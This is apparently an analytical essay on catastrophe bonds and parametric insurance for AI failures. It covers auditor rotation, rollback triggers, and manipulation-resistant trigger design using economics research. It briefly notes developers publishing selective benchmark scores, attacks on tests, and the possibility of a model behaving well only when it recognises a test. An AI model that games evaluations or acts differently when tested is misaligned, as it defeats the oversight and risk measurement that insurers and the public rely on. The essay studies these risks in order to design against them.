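Under the proposal, accredited auditors would rate each developer's risk management and the credibility of its trigger. Because auditors paid by the companies they rate have a conflict of interest, as credit rating agencies do, a neutral body would assign them in rotation from an approved pool. Auditors could not sell consulting to the same company or receive fees that depended on the result, and an oversight board would recheck some audits at random.

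Rotation would stop a developer from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would work less well if few firms were qualified. With four firms, each would return to the same developer every four years, and a firm known for being harsh might have more trouble getting records. Each new auditor would also know less about the company than the one it replaced.

All the auditors would still depend on what the developer showed them. The proposal requires approved, systematic tests, which make audits comparable but also give developers a fixed target to train for. It penalizes biased or incompetent auditors but contains no penalty for developers. If the board rechecked one audit in five and noticed a deception half the time, the chance of catching it would be 10%. Deterring a developer that saved $4 million a year by misleading its auditor would then take a penalty of nearly $40 million.

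It is also unclear what the ratings would mean. The proposal describes an audit as a certificate of good practice rather than a forecast, and a developer can follow every recommended practice and still have a dangerous system. Yet auditors would evaluate μ and s, which together with the trigger determine the chance of a payout.

The auditors could help address the problem of narrow triggers if they rated how well a bond protects victims separately from how much risk it poses to investors. But some buyer or regulator would have to care about that rating. A licensing rule that set a minimum standard for triggers would do more to address the problem than the bond market could.

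### The critics' case

Leung and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to be the fifth of six structures to appear for losses from one widely used model, before only a government backstop. The main obstacle is that the market has no accepted trigger. An outage, a rollback (withdrawing a new model version and restoring an old one) or a postmortem (a company's written account of a failure) may not track what insurers lose. Unlike a hurricane, a change that makes a model worse at certain tasks is not an external event and has no natural scale of severity.

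Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as low in a bond whose sponsor insures or uses AI systems and doesn't control the model's provider, just as Hannover Re doesn't control Amazon. That rating doesn't carry over to Reti and Weil's bond, because its sponsor is the provider.

Trout and colleagues respond to Reti and Weil. They include catastrophe bonds among four ways to cover extreme AI losses, alongside an insurer owned jointly by the developers, special liability rules and government backstops. But they point out that full collateral is expensive and that bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. They also doubt that a bond would reveal the true risk, because the product is complex and developers know far more than investors do. Someone would still have to carry out an expensive risk assessment before the sale. They conclude that bonds "cannot substitute for the machinery of standard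 setting, underwriting, and auditing". Weil is listed as a contributor to that report, but contributors do not necessarily agree with all of it.

This weakens Reti and Weil's claim that even a failed sale would be informative, by suggesting that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might refuse a 14% coupon because they put the expected loss at 10%, but they might also refuse because they couldn't understand the trigger or feared a crash in their other holdings.

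### When withdrawing a model triggers the bond

Rollbacks are a tempting trigger because they are public and easy to date, but a responsible developer should quickly roll back a model that turns out to be faulty.

Suppose a fault costs customers $3 million a day, of which the developer expects to bear $500,000. Withdrawing the model would cost the developer $2 million in lost business, so withdrawal is cheaper than leaving the model in service if the fix will take more than four days. Now suppose withdrawal also triggers a bond that pays the victims, and that the trigger costs the developer $20 million by raising the coupon on its next bond and alarming customers. Withdrawal is then cheaper only if the fix will take more than 44 days, by which time customers would have lost $132 million.

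If the developer receives the payout, it has the opposite incentive, to withdraw models unnecessarily. If a withdrawal cost $2 million and triggered a $100 million payment, almost any model would be worth withdrawing. Requiring proof of harm would prevent most of that abuse, but it would not make a developer that fears the trigger withdraw a faulty model sooner. A contract would do better to measure the harm itself, including harm before the withdrawal, so that leaving a faulty model in service made a trigger more likely.

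### What the proposers can answer

Reti and Weil's plan already includes many of the mechanisms Trout and colleagues want. Developers would have to publish risk measures and accept outside audits before investors would buy. The two sides disagree mostly about what comes first. Reti and Weil expect small, custom-made bonds to appear while the index matures, and market participants to discover which triggers work. That is possible, but investors may wait for the audits while developers wait for investors. A legal requirement to buy cover could break the deadlock, but companies might then have to buy cover that has a bad trigger.

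The escrow design is a good answer to the basis risk objection that outages and rollbacks don't track losses, because a court would look at actual harm before releasing any money. But waiting for a court removes the speed that makes parametric cover attractive.

Proponents of AI risk bonds present them as a complement to insurance, for failures too unpredictable for insurers to price. They concede that a fully collateralised bond lacks the usual efficiency of insurance, which comes from pooling many independent risks. But they argue that pooling works badly for rare, severe failures, and that victims of such a failure need money that doesn't depend on an insurer's survival. This is a reasonable argument for collateral regardless of who writes the trigger.

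### The market in late 2026

Evans (2026) reported in September, in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, that Hannover Re's cloud outage bond was the only cyber catastrophe bond so far that year. Brittany Baker of CyberCube described AI risk as a future opportunity for bond investors.

Catastrophe bonds that cover cyber losses already carry some AI risk. If an AI-run attack causes losses on ordinary cyber policies, a bond tied to those losses can pay out without proof that an AI was responsible. In July, Willard (2026) reported in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that the investment manager Man Group believed current cyber bonds could cope with disruption from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The main market for cyber bonds had reached $1.235 billion by the end of 2025, according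 to Artemis, more than twice Reti and Weil's starting estimate for AI bonds.

The terrorism bond shows that investors will also accept the risk of a disaster that people cause on purpose. The insurer AXA XL bought $67.5 million of protection through it at a fairly ordinary price. But AXA XL has no influence over terrorists, whereas a developer that sponsored an AI bond would control the system whose failure triggered it.

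## Which trigger designs withstand an insured party that optimises against them

The table below compares the cases so far by who could gain from the trigger and who could influence it. It leaves out the proposed AI catastrophe bonds because nobody has issued one.

| Case | Who gets the money | Who can move the metric | Who reports it | What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rainfall insurance | Farmers | Anyone who can reach a gauge | Federal weather agency | Ranchers blocked gauges | The agency drops suspect gauges before payment |
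| Paris temperature bets | Traders | Anyone near the sensor | Météo-France | Two suspicious spikes | Bets moved to another single sensor |
| Drought cover in India, Kenya and Malawi | Farmers, herders, a government | Mostly nobody, though someone chooses the model's inputs | Weather stations, satellites, a model | Losses without payouts | Malawi's insurer corrected its crop data |
| Jamaica's hurricane bonds | The government | Nobody | US National Hurricane Center | Beryl narrowly missed the trigger | The 2026 bond is likelier to pay |
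| Pandemic bonds | Poor countries and aid bodies | Governments, by testing less | Governments, through the WHO | Late payment or none | Critics urged spending on surveillance instead |
| Mariah Re | An insurer | The firm compiling storm bulletins | The same firm | A late list of towns cost investors $88 million | Later bonds define the calculation more clearly |
| Hovnanian swaps | Swap buyers | Hovnanian | A committee of market firms | A lender paid for a default | A missed payment must reflect real deterioration |
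| Cumulus Re | Hannover Re | Cloud providers | Parametrix | CrowdStrike's failure fell outside the cover | The 2026 bond added European regions |
| aiSure | AI vendors' customers or a model's user | Vendor and customer, by choosing cases | Usually one of them | Inputs changed and accuracy fell | No general repair is public |
| Driverless cars | Nobody yet | The developer | The developer | Vague counts, late and incomplete reports | California replaced disengagement reports |
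| AI scores and incident reports | Nobody yet | The developer, sometimes the model | Developers and evaluators | Selective scores, attacks on tests | More outside review, mostly voluntary |

People who distorted a trigger, or planned to, chose a part that was easy to change, such as a funnel on open grassland or an interest payment that would have stayed within the Hovnanian group. Most fixes came after the damage, and the better ones tied the trigger more closely to a real condition.

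The ranchers and swap buyers wanted a bad reading because it brought them money. Cruise left out the dragging, and AI companies published their best scores, because a bad reading would have lost them business. No case combines the two motives, since nobody is known to have paid an AI developer a large sum for a failing score. The evidence for the remedies below therefore comes from other markets and from economic theory.

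Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the theory of insurance fraud into two branches, one in which the insurer spends money to verify claims and one in which the policyholder spends money to make a false claim look genuine. A trigger's designer can make verification less expensive, make falsification more expensive, and reduce what the policyholder gains from a false reading.

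### Replacing the cliff with a slope

Suppose a policy pays $10 million once a model's measured error rate reaches 5%. An insured party that moves the measurement from 4.95% to 5.05% gains the full $10 million. If the payout instead rises evenly from zero at 5% to $10 million at 15%, each percentage point above 5% adds $1 million, so the same change gains the insured party $50,000.

The slope gives more developers a reason to manipulate the reading, though. Suppose shifting the reading by x points costs $2 million × x². With the cliff, a developer at 3% can spend $8 million to reach 5% and collect $10 million. With the slope, the most profitable shift is a quarter of a point, which costs $125,000 and brings in $250,000. But almost every developer above 5% would profit from that shift, including those with honest claims. The insurer therefore faces routine padding, which it can allow for in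 the premium, instead of a few ruinous frauds.

A sloped payout is much less effective against manipulation that costs the same at any size. If a developer can spend $500,000 to send test questions to a much weaker model and push the error rate to 15%, it still collects $10 million.

Stepped payouts usually reduce basis risk. Ery and Koch cite earlier work in which stepped payouts matched losses better than all-or-nothing ones. The exception is a buyer whose whole loss occurs at a single threshold. If a company loses a $10 million contract as soon as its error rate passes 5%, a stepped payout of $1 million at 6% would leave it $9 million short.

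### Who receives the money

If the payout goes to someone who can't move the metric, as with Hannover Re's cloud bond, the party that controls the metric has no reason to fake a failure, but it does have a reason to hide one. That party also gets no compensation for its own losses.

The recipient can also pay the controller to set off the trigger, as GSO did with Hovnanian. This is worthwhile only if the payout exceeds the controller's cost of doing so. An insurer should therefore estimate that cost before setting the limit, and count payouts from other contracts on the same trigger towards that limit, because the recipient can hold several.

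An industry-wide index reduces an insured company's control over the trigger because the company's losses are only part of the total. If 20 companies had equal losses, one would have to triple its reported losses to raise the total by 10%. This protection may be weak for AI, where a few developers dominate. A developer that accounted for 40% of the losses would only have to report 25% more to raise the total by the same amount.

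Dilution also weakens the reward for care, as with the industry-wide trigger that Reti and Weil considered. Basis risk is high because the index may stay low when one developer has a very bad year and its rivals don't.

### Several outside readings

An outside monitor makes the metric harder to distort, because the developer has to deceive the monitor instead of choosing which data to send. The basis risk can still be large, since outsiders can measure downtime far more easily than wrong answers. A single monitor may also have its own interest in the result.

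A contract that uses several monitors needs a rule for combining their readings. *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) studies which formula makes it most expensive to push a benchmark to a chosen value. The model concerns market prices, but the reasoning also applies to test results. In the model, a manipulator pays a fixed cost for each source it corrupts, plus a variable cost that rises at an increasing rate the further it moves that source's reading. Honest readings are assumed to cluster symmetrically around one value, and the formula must return the central value of any symmetric set of readings.

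The mean is best if only the variable cost matters, and the median if only the fixed cost matters. When both matter and all honest readings agree, the paper finds that the best choice is a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest readings and averages the rest. The larger the fixed costs, the more readings it should discard.

Suppose five firms measure a model's error rate at 3.8%, 4.0%, 4.1%, 4.3% and 4.4%, and the policy pays at 5%:

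| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest result | 4.12% | 4.1% |
| Cheapest attack at $400,000 per firm, whatever the distance | $0.4 million (one firm) | $1.2 million (three firms) |
| Cheapest attack at $1 million × distance² for each firm | $3.9 million | $1.7 million |

A bribed tester can report any score, so corrupting an AI test probably resembles the middle row, which favours using the median. The median offers no protection if one act moves every source, for example if the developer recognises all five firms and serves them a better model. It can also hide a real failure that only one tester found. It is less precise than the mean, with a variance about 57% higher when there are many testers and their errors are normally distributed.

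Whether a trigger withstands manipulation depends on how the cost of the attack compares with the money at stake. In Hernando-Veciana's example, a trader on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency lending platform, spent $10 million distorting the price feed that valued the trader's collateral, then borrowed and withdrew more than $116 million.

### How much weight each reading deserves

Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, study a financial benchmark administrator who sees the prices and sizes of trades, cannot fine anyone and must use a weighted average of prices. The administrator wants to minimise the benchmark's average squared error as an estimate of fair value. Each trader privately knows how much they would gain from distorting the benchmark. To distort it, they must trade at a price away from fair value, and they lose more money the further away it is.

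The World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014) summarises an early version of the two economists' proposal, which gives small trades almost no weight because they are cheap to fake. The weight rises with trade size and then levels off, so that a trader with an unusually large stake can't dominate the result. An index of AI incidents could similarly give little weight to an anonymous complaint, give more to one backed by bank records, and limit the weight of any one customer.

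They also found that a manipulation-free benchmark is usually impossible. Even where one is possible, it isn't the most accurate choice, because it has to use honest data inefficiently.

Their main example is LIBOR, an interest rate based on banks' reports of their own borrowing costs. Banks understated these costs to look creditworthy, and also misreported them to profit from contracts tied to the rate. An AI developer with a parametric policy would have a similar mix of motives. Punishing the reporters also discouraged participation. Of the 44 banks that had contributed to EURIBOR, the equivalent euro rate, 18 had left by 2014 as banks grew warier of penalties and lawsuits. AI companies that share data voluntarily could stop just as easily.

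### Random audits

Bourgeon and Picard (2012), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, calculate how often an insurer must check claims to deter false ones. In their model an audit always exposes a false claim. For a policyholder who doesn't mind risk, the required audit rate simplifies to

I / (I + B),

where I is the payout and B is what a caught claimant loses. A $10 million claim with a $30 million penalty needs a 25% chance of an audit. If audits miss half of all false claims, which the model doesn't allow for, the rate has to be 50%.

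The insurer also has to keep its promise to audit. Once everyone is honest, audits cost money and find nothing, so the insurer is tempted to skip them. Without a binding commitment, some fraud persists in the model, at the level where an audit saves as much on average as it costs. If an audit costs $200,000 and rejecting a false claim saves $10 million, about 2% of claims will be false.

Insurers can make auditing more profitable by using it to find technical reasons to pay honest claimants less. Bourgeon and Picard show that this "nitpicking" can be worthwhile when the insurer can't commit to audits, even though it makes cover less certain. Paying an independent auditor in advance for a fixed number of checks seems to suit a parametric policy better, because the policy's appeal depends on certainty.

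Audits can be partly targeted. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2008) find that the best strategy is to refer claims with certain "red flags" to investigators. A developer may learn what the flags are and avoid them, so some checks should still be random. Auditing before payment adds little basis risk but delays the payout.

### Keeping the scoring rule secret

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines when this kind of unpredictability works in pay schemes. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. The employer wants a balance of both, and commits to choosing at random between two linear pay formulas, each favouring a different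 task.

A worker who dislikes risk balances the two tasks to insure against the draw, but the employer has to pay the worker for bearing the extra risk. Secrecy is the better choice when the worker has only a slight preference between the tasks, dislikes risk strongly, and produces much more value by doing both. Small or closely correlated measurement errors also make it more attractive. It is the worse choice if the worker has no private information or doesn't dislike risk enough to balance the tasks.

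That last condition is a problem for AI insurance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether test A counts for 80% of a score and test B for 20%, or the reverse. Each test counts for half on average, so a developer that doesn't mind risk and finds test A easier will work only on test A. For a company with billions in revenue, a few million dollars of uncertain premium is hardly a risk.

A secret payout formula also prevents the buyer from judging basis risk. It makes more sense to publish the formula and hide the test questions, or to choose which real decisions to examine only after the model has made them.

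### Tying the payout to a real loss

Requiring proof of loss also limits what an insured party can gain from a false reading. According to Avanzi and colleagues, FloodFlash requires it in the United States but not in Britain.

By cheating, the hypothetical developer in the first section could raise its chance of a $20 million payout by 30 percentage points, for an expected gain of $6 million. Cheating would cost it $3.5 million, including the expected penalty. If the policy also requires proof of a serious loss, and the developer suffers one in only 10% of years, cheating adds at most 10 points. The expected gain is then at most $2 million, which is less than the cost.

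But the developer could wait for a real loss and then distort the next test, again gaining up to 30 points, or $6 million. The contract should therefore use readings from the period when the loss occurred, taken before anyone knew of it. The second condition can be a wider measurement instead of proof of loss, as in the cotton contract for Mali, though either kind leaves some genuine losses unpaid.

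Capping the payout below the loss discourages deliberate failures. If a policy pays at most 80% of the damage, each $1 million of real damage leaves the policyholder at least $200,000 worse off. The cap works only if the loss is verified, because a fixed payout below the average loss may still exceed a particular loss. The policy also never covers the policyholder's full loss.

*Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) partly supports sharing losses and avoiding sudden jumps in payout, though it doesn't support any particular cap. In its model, a party with a certain income who doesn't mind risk contracts with a party who dislikes risk and has an uncertain income, which the second party can falsify at a cost. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that prevents falsification sets a payment that is flat over a lower range of incomes,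 then rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income. Intuitively, a gentler slope reduces the gain from each falsified dollar. The paper also finds that the best contract overall may allow some falsification.

### Rewarding one part of safety

Setting the premium by test score creates a problem even if nobody cheats, because a developer can improve the score by neglecting whatever the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model this with a worker who divides attention among tasks. The worker's pay is a linear function of measured results, and spending more time on one task makes it harder to spend time on the others.

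"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) proves that if work is worth nothing without a task that can't be measured, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for the measurable task. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some work on known tests, the others search for unknown failures, and the value of their work is the number in one group multiplied by the number in the other. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a premium discount draws nine engineers to the known tests, the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9, and if it draws all ten, the value falls to zero. A flat premium would be better than the discount.

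The result depends on the developer doing some safety work without a discount and being willing to divide it sensibly. Reputation and lawsuits may ensure this, but perhaps not at every company. The result also assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if doing it makes the other task easier, as when the same monitoring tools serve both. The main question is therefore whether benchmark work helps or displaces deeper safety work, and the answer probably varies between companies. They also find that restrictions can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure, which supports insurance conditions such as a minimum number of staff investigating new failures.

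### Setting a pass mark that people will cheat to reach

Carmakers have used software that reduces a vehicle's emissions only during official tests. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, ask how to design a test when the person being tested can secretly cheat in this way, at a cost. In their model, the tester knows the cost, which rises with the size of the lie, and announces the rules in advance. Everyone wants to pass, whether or not they deserve to. The main result also assumes that one big lie costs no more than two smaller ones that add up to it, and that faking a top score is relatively costly.

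Under these assumptions, the insurer should set the pass mark above the real standard. Suppose it wants to give a $6 million discount to models that are at least 90% reliable, and faking a score costs $1 million per percentage point. It should set the pass mark at 96%. Raising an 89% model's score to 96% would cost $7 million, which is more than the discount, so its developer doesn't try. Developers with models between 90% and 96% fake the difference and pass. The insurer approves the right models, although many of the scores are false.

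The waste falls on developers that deserved the discount. One with a model at 91% spends $5 million on faking to save $6 million.

If faking costs only $300,000 per point, even a pass mark of 100% is too low, because the developer of any model above 80% can afford to reach it. The best test then passes some substandard models at random so that their developers don't cheat. A model at 85%, for example, would pass a quarter of the time on its honest score. If faking is free, the insurer learns nothing from the test unless it can detect falsification. An insurer that relies on AI scores should probably fund detection first.

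Perez-Richet and Skreta, Duffie and Dworczak, and Lacker and Weinberg use quite different models, but all find that the best design may leave some manipulation in place. Trying to remove all of it can sacrifice more accuracy or protection than it saves. Few insurers, however, would want to sell a policy that assumes good customers will cheat.

### A policy assembled from these parts

Suppose a developer sells a model that approves invoices to 200 companies. It buys a one-year policy with a $10 million limit and these terms:

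- The customers receive the money, divided according to how many invoices each ran through the model.
- After the year ends, five testing firms each draw 1,000 decisions at random from logs that the customers keep, and judge which were wrong. No customer may supply more than 5% of a sample.
- The median of the five error rates sets the payout, which rises evenly from zero at 5% to $10 million at 15%.
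- No customer receives more than 80% of its documented losses from wrong decisions.
- An auditor, paid in advance, checks a quarter of the customers' records and claims at random before payment.
- The developer repays 10% of any payout and gets no discount for benchmark scores.
- If the developer obstructs the testers, the error rate counts as 15%.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-decision audit, a single sample had a 5% chance of exceeding the 5% threshold when the true error rate was 4%, and a 90% chance when it was 6%. If a payout requires at least three of five independent samples to exceed the threshold, the chance of a payout is about 0.1% at a true error rate of 4% and 99% at 6%.

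### Trying to make the error rate look worse

The customers have the most to gain from a high error rate. Suppose the true rate is 6%, so the total payout is $1 million. One customer handles 30% of the invoices and is due $300,000. Its documented losses are $1 million, which caps its payout at $800,000. The customer then alters its records so that another 10% of its decisions look wrong.

If the customer supplied 30% of each sample, it could raise the measured rate by three points and its payout to the cap, gaining $500,000. The 5% limit on each customer's share reduces the rise to half a point and the gain to $150,000. If a customer that is caught loses its $300,000 payout and another $150,000 in costs, a 25% chance of detection is just enough to deter it. Without the limit, the chance would have to be about 53%. The margin is thin, because the chance of detection is only 12.5% if the auditor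 misses half the altered records.

A Hovnanian-style deal, in which customers pay the developer to trigger a payout, is difficult here. If the failures were real, the insurance would return at most 80 cents for each dollar the customers lost. To profit, they would have to forge both the errors and the losses at enough companies to move the median.

### Trying to make the error rate look better

The developer would like a low rate. If the true rate were 8%, it would owe only $300,000 of the $3 million payout, but it might also lose $5 million in business if the result became public. Keeping the result confidential would give the developer less reason to want a low rate, but it would also deprive other buyers of a warning.

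The developer can't prepare the model for the sample, since the testers choose decisions that the model has already made. For the same reason, it is hard for a model to behave well only when it recognises a test. The developer could instead offer customers discounts for cleaning up their logs. To cut the error rate from 8% to 5%, it would need to remove three-eighths of the errors, which would take at least eight customers because of the 5% limit per customer. Eight large customers might agree, especially if the discounts were worth more than the insurance.

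It could also advise customers to send difficult invoices to their own staff. If the staff really check them, the model's errors do less harm and the lower payout is fair, although customers now pay for the checking. The contract would have to specify whether those invoices count.

Once the insurer has collected the premium, it also wants a low measured rate, and testing firms that hope for more work may report one. Choosing the firms at random from an agreed list would help. The policy has no way to detect errors that neither the customers nor the testers can recognise.

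The protection against gaming disadvantages honest customers. One that suffers a loss in January waits until the following year for payment, and then has to document the loss much as it would under an indemnity policy. Averaging also hides concentrated failures. If the model gets every invoice wrong at four customers of average size and 2% wrong at the other 196, the overall error rate is just under 4%, so those four receive nothing. The policy could let a single customer request its own audit, but that customer's payout would then depend on its own records, which would remove the protection that comes from pooling 200 companies' data.
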